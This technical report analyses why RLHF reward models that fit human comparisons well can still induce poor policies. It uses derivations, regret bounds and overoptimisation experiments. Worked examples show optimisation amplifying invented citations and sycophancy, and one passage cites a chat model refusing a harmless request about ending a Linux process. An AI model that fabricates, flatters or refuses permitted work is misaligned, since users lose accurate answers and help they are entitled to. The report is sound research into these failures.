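# Training reward models for the policies they produce: maximum likelihood and policy-aware losses

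## How a reward model is fitted and then used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a statistical model turns their choices into a numerical score, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores. This is practical where tone, safety or creativity matter, because an annotator can seldom write down the one correct answer but can usually tell which of two answers is better (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

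The procedure produces two models, the reward model and the language model trained with it. Developers usually check the reward model by how well it predicts human choices, but users interact only with the language model.

### From a prompt to a label

For each prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$. This distribution is the policy, $\pi(y|x)$. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a pretrained model fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations.

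To collect a comparison, developers take a prompt from a collection $\rho$, draw two responses to it from a sampling distribution $\mu$, and ask a person which is better. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Someone asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The person prefers GPT-4's answer, so the comparison is stored as the prompt, GPT-4's answer as the winner $y_w$, and Flan-T5-XXL's answer as the loser $y_l$.

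The sampling distribution is often the reference policy, but it does not have to be. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) ran some of the experiments in *Direct Preference Optimization* on 170,000 dialogues released by Anthropic. They could not identify the language model that generated the responses.

The labels are noisy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two well-known RLHF projects in which the agreement rates between annotators were 68% and 72%. A model of the labels therefore has to predict the probability of each label, not just the most likely one.

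### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that an unknown function $r^*(x,y)$, the true reward, measures the quality of each response, and that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$p^*(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Lambert's *Reward Modeling* derives the logistic form from an older one, in which each item has a positive strength $p$ and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Setting $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{r_i}$ gives $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

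Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. For comparison with the agreement rates above, if every pair were equally hard and two independent annotators each picked the better response with probability 0.8, they would agree 68% of the time. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4. Real pairs vary in difficulty. Annotators also differ from one another, but the basic model ignores this and assumes that everyone's choices reflect the same $r^*$.

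A reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, with parameters $\phi$, stands in for the true reward. Developers commonly build it from a language model by adding a small linear layer that turns the final hidden state into a single number. They then fit it by maximum likelihood, which means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

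where the average runs over the recorded comparisons. A pair that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 2 contributes 0.13 to the loss, and a pair it ranks wrongly by the same margin contributes 2.13. If only the linear layer is trainable, the whole exercise reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the loss sees only reward differences within a prompt. Add any function $f(x)$ to the reward and it cancels:

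$$\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) + f(x)\big) - \big(r_\phi(x,y_l) + f(x)\big) = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l).$$

Comparisons cannot determine this constant, however many are collected. A developer who sees a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore cannot tell which prompt received the better answer. The data do constrain the scale of the reward, because doubling every score makes the predicted choices more extreme, and those predictions may not match the observed choices.

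### Optimising a policy against the reward model

The simplest way to use the reward model would be to search for the policy with the highest expected score. Korbak and colleagues point out that this policy would give the same top-scoring response every time, even if the reward were perfectly accurate. The expected score is an average of the responses' scores, weighted by the policy's probability of giving each response, so it is highest when all the probability is on the response with the highest score.

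RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from its starting point:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta > 0$ controls how strongly the objective penalises divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty preserves variety and also keeps the policy near responses on which the reward model is likely to be accurate, a purpose that Rafailov and colleagues stress. In practice, developers usually optimise this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples responses, scores them and adjusts the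 policy in small steps.

The objective has an exact solution, which takes a few lines to derive. Fix one prompt and write the KL term inside the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big].$$

The denominator on the right is nearly a probability distribution; it only fails to sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z_r(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, gives a proper distribution

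$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_r(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

and the objective for that prompt becomes

$$\beta\log Z_r(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_r(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The policy appears only in the KL term, which reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi_r$. So $\pi_r$ is the policy that the reward $r$ induces. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the argument for an agent's whole trajectories. The derivation allows $\pi$ to be any distribution, but a network with finitely many parameters may only approximate $\pi_r$.

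The comparisons leave undetermined any constant $f(x)$ added to the reward for each prompt, but the induced policy does not depend on it. Adding $f(x)$ multiplies both the numerator and $Z_r(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, and the factor cancels.

Suppose that a prompt has two possible responses, that the reference policy gives the worse one 80% of the time and the better one 20%, and that the better one's reward is higher by 1. The optimal policy's odds on the better response are then $0.25 \times e^{1/\beta}$, so a smaller $\beta$ makes that response more likely.

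| $\beta$ | Probability of the better response | KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.216 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.109 |
| 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.474 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 1.607 |

At $\beta = 10$, training barely changes the policy. At $\beta = 1$, the worse response is still more likely, even though the reward model ranks the pair correctly. The two responses are equally likely at $\beta \approx 0.72$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the policy almost never produces the worse response. Only the ratio $r/\beta$ enters the formula, so overstating every reward gap by a factor of two has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

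### Policy value and regret

The optimiser works with $r_\phi$, but people care about $r^*$. The natural yardstick for a finished policy is therefore the same objective with the true reward put back:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) calls this the oracle objective, because computing it requires knowing $r^*$. This report calls it the policy value. The best policy $\pi^*$ is the one the true reward induces, and the regret of any other policy $\pi$ is $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures the same difference, with $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$.

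The derivation above already contains a formula for regret. With $r = r^*$ it gives

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\beta\log Z_{r^*}(x)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big).$$

For $\pi = \pi^*$ the KL term vanishes, so $J(\pi^*)$ equals the first term alone. Subtracting, and leaving the average over prompts implicit,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

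Regret is thus a distance between policies, averaged over responses drawn from $\pi$, the policy that training produced. A response can account for much of the regret even if it almost never appears in that average. If the reward model badly underrates a good response, the policy almost never gives it, and the probability it should have had goes to other responses, which the policy then gives too often.

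In the two-response example with $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy gives the better response with probability 0.649 and has a value of 0.412, counting the worse response's reward as zero. The untrained reference policy has a value of 0.2. If the reward model ranks the responses correctly but assigns a reward gap of 2 instead of 1, the induced policy gives the better response 93% of the time. Its divergence from $\pi^*$ is 0.225, and its regret is half of that, 0.113. This policy gives the better response more often than the best policy does, but it loses over half of the available improvement because the added penalty for diverging from the reference policy exceeds the added reward.

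### Fitting the policy directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, runs the closed-form solution backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) - \beta\log Z_r(x) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_r(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big].$$

The term $\beta\log Z_r(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. A developer can drop the separate reward network, define the reward as $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\theta$ are the weights of the language model, and minimise the usual loss over $\theta$. Fitting the reward then also fits the policy, without reinforcement learning. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, note that with unlimited data the loss has the same minimiser as the two-stage procedure.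 This equivalence assumes that the policy class is flexible enough to express the solution. DPO is still a maximum-likelihood fit to comparisons drawn from $\mu$, so Feng and colleagues class it, like ordinary reward modelling, as a method not designed to maximise $J$.

### The two objectives side by side

With unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry loss is the cross-entropy between people's true choice probabilities $p^*$ and the probabilities $p_\phi$ that the reward model predicts. Cross-entropy equals the entropy of $p^*$, which no choice of $\phi$ can alter, plus a KL divergence. Maximum likelihood therefore solves

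$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;(y,y')\sim\mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y\succ y'|x)\,\|\,p_\phi(y\succ y'|x)\big)\Big],$$

where each divergence compares two biased coins. A developer who wanted the best policy would instead choose the reward model whose induced policy has the least regret:

$$\min_\phi\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{r_\phi}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

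Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) make the same comparison in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* and observe that maximum likelihood does not account for the policy that the reward will later induce. The likelihood objective averages errors in predicted choices over pairs from $\mu$, which is fixed during the fit, while the regret objective averages over responses from the induced policy, which changes with $\phi$.

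The difference does not matter when the class of reward models contains $r^*$ (up to a constant per prompt), the data are unlimited, and $\mu$ has full coverage, meaning that a chain of comparisons links any two responses to the same prompt. The true reward then brings the likelihood objective to zero, and any other reward that does so must match $r^*$ on every difference within a prompt. Any such reward therefore induces $\pi^*$ and has zero regret. Shi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for exact optimisation, that two-stage RLHF and DPO both attain the best possible value when the reward class contains $r^*$ and the policy class contains $\pi^*$.

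Each of these conditions can fail. A finite dataset leaves errors in the estimated differences, and incomplete coverage leaves some differences undetermined. The reward class can also be misspecified, meaning that none of its members reproduces the true preferences. Shi and colleagues consider misspecification common in practice and cite InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, which paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that, for the rewards DPO can express, maximum likelihood projects $r^*$ onto the class, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The same algebra applies to any other class. The weights matter only when the class does not contain $r^*$. They then determine which errors remain in the fitted reward, and maximizing the likelihood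 does not ensure that these are the errors that harm the policy least.

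## How an accurate reward model can still produce a poor policy

Researchers first named this problem in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to predict how its environment responds to each action and a planner uses the predictions to choose actions. The prediction model is trained to maximise the likelihood of the next state, but the developer wants high reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) called this problem objective mismatch, which arises when a developer optimises one objective in the hope that a second, often uncorrelated, measure will also improve.

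In one of their tasks, cartpole, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. They took a prediction model whose controller earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. Because they searched for such a model deliberately, the result proves only that accurate models with bad controllers exist. They also compared 1,000 ordinary cartpole models. Models with higher likelihood tended to earn higher reward when likelihood was measured on states that an expert controller visits, but there was no clear trend when it was measured across the whole range of states. In *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) surveyed the work that followed and reported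 that predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the chosen actions.

In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) applied the idea to RLHF, where the reward model takes the place of the prediction model. One of their examples is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, which only means stopping a running program. They suspect that reward models overvalue features that do not help the user, such as safety warnings, and that the optimiser then exploits the error. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" in *Lecture 8*.

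*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper and does not derive the conditions under which the mismatch does harm. We can derive them from the formulas for the induced policy and its regret.

### Exponential weight on overrated responses

The Bradley-Terry loss weights an error in a response's reward according to how often that response appears in comparisons. The effect of the same error on the induced policy grows exponentially with the size of the error. If the reward model overrates one response by $\delta$, the policy's odds on that response are $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times what they should be. At $\beta = 0.1$, overrating a response by 1 multiplies its odds by about 22,000.

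Suppose that one in a thousand responses from the reference policy contains an invented citation. Ordinary responses have a true reward of 0, and the flawed ones have −1. The reward model scores every ordinary response correctly but gives the flawed ones +1. If both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy, only about two in 1,000 test comparisons pair a flawed response with an ordinary one. The error raises the expected loss from 0.6929 to 0.6938, which few developers would notice. With $\beta = 0.1$, however, 96% of the induced policy's responses contain an invented citation. Its policy value is −1.60, compared with −0.001 for the reference policy.

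Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for such shifts. Let $g(x,y)$ be any bounded measure of a response. Their main interest is sycophancy, so $g$ might be 1 if the response endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it does not. For each prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z_r(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big).$$

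The formula follows from the closed form of the induced policy. The average of $g$ under $\pi_r$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z_r$, where $Z_r$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Setting $g = r^*$ shows that optimisation raises the expected true reward exactly when the true reward covaries positively with the exponentiated model reward over responses from the reference policy. The Bradley-Terry loss does not measure this covariance.

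The sign of the covariance can change as optimisation gets stronger. When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so average scores decide whether a behaviour becomes more common, but the highest scores matter most when $\beta$ is small. Suppose 99% of sycophantic answers score −0.5, the other 1% score 2, and all non-sycophantic answers score 0. The average sycophantic answer scores −0.475, so light optimisation makes sycophancy rarer, as does optimisation at $\beta = 0.5$. At $\beta = 0.4$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is 1.77 for sycophantic answers and 1 for the rest, so sycophancy becomes more common than it was before training. A developer who checks a lightly optimised policy therefore cannot assume that further optimisation will change its behaviour in the same direction.

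### A fit that depends on which pairs people compare

The exponential weighting amplifies whatever errors the reward model contains, and under misspecification those errors depend on the sampling distribution $\mu$.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, study the case in which no reward function reproduces people's choices, for instance because a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Let both responses in a pair come independently from $\mu$, and write $P(z \succ \mu)$ for the probability that people prefer $z$ to a random response from $\mu$. Differentiating the expected log-likelihood with respect to the reward of one response $z$ gives

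$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r(z)} \;\propto\; \mu(z)\,\big[P(z \succ \mu) - P_{\text{BT}}(z \succ \mu)\big],$$

where $P_{\text{BT}}$ is the fitted model's prediction. At the best fit this derivative is zero for every response that $\mu$ can produce. The fitted model therefore predicts every response's average win rate correctly, although it may predict individual pairs wrongly.

By their Theorem 2, if the best fit under $\mu$ is wrong about some pair $(y, y')$, then another distribution $\mu'$ over the same responses gives a different fit. One such $\mu'$ comes from halving the probability of every response except $y'$ and giving the freed probability to $y'$. The win rate of $y$ against $\mu'$ is then half its win rate against $\mu$, plus half the probability that $y$ beats $y'$. The old fit predicts the first term correctly but the second wrongly, so its predicted win rate against $\mu'$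 is wrong. The best fit under $\mu'$ must predict this win rate correctly, so it cannot be the old fit.

Munos and colleagues compare Bradley-Terry scores to chess ratings. A player's rating summarises their results against the opponents they faced. If some players have an unusual advantage over particular opponents, the choice of opponents affects the rating even in the long run, because ratings cannot fully explain every result.

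Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, derives an approximate formula for the fit. For one prompt, let $\ell_{ij}$ be the log-odds that people prefer response $i$ to response $j$, and let $\rho_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons devoted to that pair. When the log-odds are small, each pair's excess loss is about one eighth of the squared error in its log-odds. Maximum likelihood then approximately solves a weighted least-squares problem:

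$$\min_r\; \sum_{(i,j)} \rho_{ij}\,\big(\ell_{ij} - (r_i - r_j)\big)^2.$$

This is the same kind of projection that Gopalan and colleagues found for DPO, but here the cause is human inattention. Some differences between responses take more effort to notice than others, so the observed log-odds need not be proportional to the differences in reward.

Xing's example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to B and A to C with log-odds $\varepsilon$ each, and B to C with log-odds $5\varepsilon$, because C's flaw is obvious next to B but hard to spot next to A. The majority prefers the better response in every pair. But if each pair is compared equally often, the fitted rewards are $8\varepsilon/3$ for A, $10\varepsilon/3$ for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first although A has the highest true reward.

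The reversal occurs because the observed log-odds are inconsistent. For any reward function, the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C must equal the gap from A to C. Here the first two gaps add up to $6\varepsilon$, but the third is $\varepsilon$, so the fit must spread a discrepancy of $5\varepsilon$ across the three gaps. If all pairs are sampled equally often, least squares changes each gap by $5\varepsilon/3$, which turns A's $\varepsilon$ lead over B into a deficit of $2\varepsilon/3$. With unequal sampling, the gaps for rarely compared pairs change more. When A–C and B–C comparisons are equally common, A ranks first only if A–B pairs make up more than half of the data.

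Xing also tested whether real votes contain such inconsistencies, using votes comparing language models on the public site Chatbot Arena. After dropping ties and pairs with few votes, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Inconsistency around cycles accounted for 4.2% of the weighted squared log-odds. In simulated votes that followed a single score per model, it averaged 2.5% and reached the observed level less than 1% of the time. The test therefore rejects the hypothesis that the votes follow a single score per model, but the misfit is small, at about 0.003 bits per comparison before correction for sampling noise. The test also pools many prompts and voters, which can create cycles even if each voter is consistent. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence was weaker (p = 0.06).

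### An example with three responses

Even if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the reward class may be too narrow to represent the true rewards. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with true rewards 0, 1 and −1. The reward model has the form $r = wf$, where $w$ is an adjustable weight and the feature $f$ is 0 for $a$, 1 for $b$ and 2 for $c$. The feature could be length, if $a$ is too short, $b$ is about right and $c$ is too long. No value of $w$ ranks $b$ above both of the others, because $b$'s feature value lies between theirs. The reference policy gives each response with probability 1/3, and $\beta = 1$. Of the comparisons, 90% are between $a$ and $b$ and 10% are between $b$ and $c$.

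The two responses in each pair differ by 1 in $f$, so the model predicts that the longer response wins with probability $\sigma(w)$ in both cases. In fact $b$ beats $a$ with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, and $c$ beats $b$ with probability $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood matches the prediction to the average:

$$\sigma(w) = 0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.1 \times 0.119 = 0.670, \qquad w = \log\frac{0.670}{0.330} \approx 0.71.$$

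The least-squares approximation gives $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-2) = 0.7$, which is close to the fitted value of $0.71$ even though the log-odds are not small. The fitted reward induces a policy with probabilities proportional to $1$, $e^{0.71}$ and $e^{1.42}$.

| | True reward | Fitted reward | Reference policy | Best policy | Induced policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.245 | 0.140 |
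| $b$ | 1 | 0.71 | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.284 |
| $c$ | −1 | 1.42 | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.576 |
| Expected true reward | | | 0 | 0.575 | −0.292 |
| KL divergence from reference | | | 0 | 0.266 | 0.148 |
| Policy value $J$ | | | 0 | 0.309 | −0.440 |

The reward model ranks 90% of the labelled pairs correctly, yet the induced policy gives the worst response 58% of the time. The policy's regret is 0.75, compared with 0.31 for the reference policy, so the developer would have done better not to train it. The reward model's accuracy on fresh labels would not reveal the problem. Because those labels are noisy, the model would agree with the annotator 67% of the time, and even a perfect reward model would agree only 75% of the time. A result of 67% would not alarm a developer, since Lambert and Calandra put the usual maximum for reward models at 60–75%.

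The formula from Shapira and colleagues gives the same fall in expected reward. Over the three equally likely responses, the covariance between the true reward and $e^{wf}$ is −0.696. Dividing by $Z_r = 2.382$ gives −0.292.

The class contains better rewards than the one maximum likelihood selects. With $w = 0$, the policy stays at the reference and has a value of 0. With $w = -0.33$, its value is about 0.055, even though this reward ranks only 10% of the labelled pairs correctly. The reward wrongly ranks $a$ above $b$, but this lowers the policy's value only slightly because $a$ is a mediocre response, whereas the maximum-likelihood fit makes its mistake on $c$, a bad response.

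### Low training error does not bound regret

Requiring a lower loss would not rule out failures like these, because no single threshold for the loss guarantees low regret for every sampling distribution. This is true even if the reward class contains $r^*$ and the policy's objective includes a KL penalty.

To prove this, take one prompt and let $S$ be a set of poor responses that the best policy produces with small total probability $q^*$. Choose a sampling distribution in which at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of pairs contain a member of $S$. Consider a reward that equals $r^*$ outside $S$ and $r^* + \delta$ inside it.

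This reward makes wrong predictions only for pairs with one response in $S$ and one outside, where the log-odds are off by $\delta$. For each such pair, the divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities is at most $\delta^2/8$, because the slope of the logistic function never exceeds 1/4. The loss therefore exceeds its minimum by at most $\varepsilon\delta^2/8$.

The induced policy's odds of giving a response in $S$ are $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the best policy's odds. Write $q$ for the resulting probability. Within $S$, and within the rest, the two policies distribute probability in the same proportions, so the regret is

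$$\beta\left[q\log\frac{q}{q^*} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-q^*}\right].$$

As $\delta$ grows, $q$ approaches 1 and the regret approaches $\beta\log(1/q^*)$. For any regret below that limit, we can choose a $\delta$ that produces it and then a sampling distribution with $\varepsilon$ small enough to meet any tolerance on the loss. If $S$ contains only the response the best policy is least likely to give, the limit is the highest regret any policy can have on this prompt. The invented citations are an example of this construction, with $\varepsilon \approx 0.002$ and $\delta = 2$. The excess loss is 0.0009, within the bound of 0.001.

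The construction shows that harmful low-loss rewards exist, but a developer will not necessarily end up with one. Maximum likelihood avoids them with a correct class, full coverage and unlimited data. With finite data it can fail badly, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the true reward is linear in known features and belongs to the class. The maximum-likelihood parameters then converge to the true ones at a rate of about $\sqrt{d/n}$, for $d$ features and $n$ comparisons, but only in a weighted distance that counts errors in directions where the compared responses differ. They find problems on which the greedy policy, which always gives the highest-scoring response, has an expected shortfall in true reward of at least 0.1 for every $n > 1$.

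For example, suppose annotators compare two good responses thousands of times, but compare a third response with one of them only once. The third response's true reward is lower by 1, so it wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If it wins, maximum likelihood gives it the highest score that the model class allows, and the greedy policy selects it. Further comparisons between the two good responses cannot correct this error.

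Zhu and colleagues show that a pessimistic version of maximum likelihood avoids the failure under certain coverage assumptions. It discounts the scores of responses that are rare in the data, and its shortfall then shrinks at the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate. They suggest that the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF can have a similar effect. Their lower bound applies only to the greedy policy, which has no such penalty.

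### When an accurate reward model is enough

Engineers have long fitted predictive models before designing controllers. Lambert and colleagues observe that this practice, known as system identification, relies on the assumption of virtually unlimited data that cover every relevant state and action. Reward modelling requires similar assumptions, and the coverage requirement can be stated precisely.

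Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, set out the standard bound. Let $\hat r$ be the fitted reward and $\hat\pi$ its induced policy. Because $\hat\pi$ maximises the objective computed with $\hat r$, the best policy $\pi^*$ cannot score higher on that objective. Replacing $r^*$ with $\hat r$ in the policy values of both policies and keeping track of the errors gives

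$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[r^* - \hat r\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\hat r - r^*\big].$$

The right-hand side is large if the reward model underrates what the best policy would give, or overrates what the trained policy does give. Now suppose that neither policy gives any response more than $C$ times as often as the reference policy does. Each average is then at most $C$ times the average absolute error under the reference policy, so

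$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2C\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big|r^* - \hat r\big|.$$

The number $C$ is a coverage coefficient. In the invented-citation example, the average error under the reference policy is only 0.002, but the trained policy gives flawed responses 957 times as often as the reference. The bound on regret is 3.8, and the actual regret is 1.60.

Zhao and colleagues define $C$ over all possible policies, which makes it the inverse of the smallest reference probability. This is very large for language. If each token of a 50-token answer has probability one half, the answer has a probability of about one in $10^{15}$, so $C$ is at least $10^{15}$. They therefore also consider a local version that counts only policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference. The KL penalty also keeps $C$ finite. If all rewards lie between 0 and $B$, no induced policy can give a response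 more than $e^{B/\beta}$ times as often as the reference does. For $B = 1$, this limit is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. A developer who lowers $\beta$ to optimize the reward more strongly therefore needs the reward model to be accurate on much rarer responses.

A sharper relation uses the variance of the error $\Delta = \hat r - r^*$. A second-order Taylor expansion of the regret gives

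$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\tilde\pi}(\Delta)$$

for each prompt, where $\tilde\pi$ is the policy induced by some reward between $r^*$ and $\hat r$. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the variance unchanged, as it should. Zhao and colleagues use an upper bound of this form to show that, for a small enough target regret, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to one over the target. Earlier analyses had one over its square.

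The variance relation also connects regret to the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose that both responses in each pair come independently from the reference policy, that all reward gaps are at most $B$ in size, and that $C$ also covers $\tilde\pi$. Let $L$ be the amount by which the expected loss exceeds its minimum. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{C\,L}{8\beta\,\sigma'(B)^2},$$

where $\sigma'(B)$ is the slope of the logistic function at $B$. The slope enters because large reward gaps produce nearly certain choices, so a sizeable error in the gap barely changes the predicted probability. With the reference policy, $\beta$ and $B$ fixed, a low enough loss does guarantee low regret, but the required loss depends on $C$. The guarantee can also be very loose: for the invented citations it is about 29, when the actual regret is 1.60.

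The error in the three-response example comes entirely from the restricted form $r = wf$. The comparisons cover all three responses, linking $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, so a reward model that could score each response freely would recover the true rewards from the same data and induce the best policy. With the restricted form, more comparisons in the same proportions would leave the error unchanged.

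The model of human choice has to be correct too. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that acts over many steps, and people who judge a step partly by where it will lead. The environment has three states: a common state with reward 0, an intermediate state with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward. The agent must pass through the intermediate state to reach the goal, and then returns to the common state for a long time. People prefer steps into the intermediate state because it leads to the goal, but standard reward learning assumes that they prefer such steps for the immediate reward.

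With unlimited comparisons that connect all the states, the fitted reward equals the long-run value that people attach to each state, up to a constant. It reproduces every choice probability without error, so neither the loss nor a held-out accuracy test would reveal a fault. Yet when the goal's reward is large enough, the policy that maximises the fitted reward stays in the intermediate state forever and earns −1 per step, the lowest possible average. The example uses an artificial environment and has no KL penalty.

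## What experiments show about reward accuracy and policy quality

To find out whether a reward model leads to good policies, researchers have to measure the true reward of the policies' responses. Collecting enough human ratings is expensive, so most studies use a large reward model instead. In the basic design, this gold reward model labels comparisons, smaller proxy reward models learn from the labels, and the gold model then scores the policies optimised against the proxies.

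### True reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 comparisons, in which the response with the higher gold score always won, and held out a tenth for validation. They then optimised against each proxy using PPO without a KL penalty and, separately, best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

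As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let $a$ and $b$ be constants that depend on the proxy. The gold score then followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The peak is at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies reached higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then found that its predictions were accurate up to $n = 60{,}000$.

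Random noise in the proxy would not make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, with both the gold score and the noise normally distributed. The expected gold score then rises with the proxy score, at a rate equal to the gold score's share of the total variance. If the two variances are equal, each extra unit of proxy score brings half a unit of gold score on average, however strong the optimisation. The observed fall therefore requires errors of another kind, such as a consistent preference for some type of bad response.

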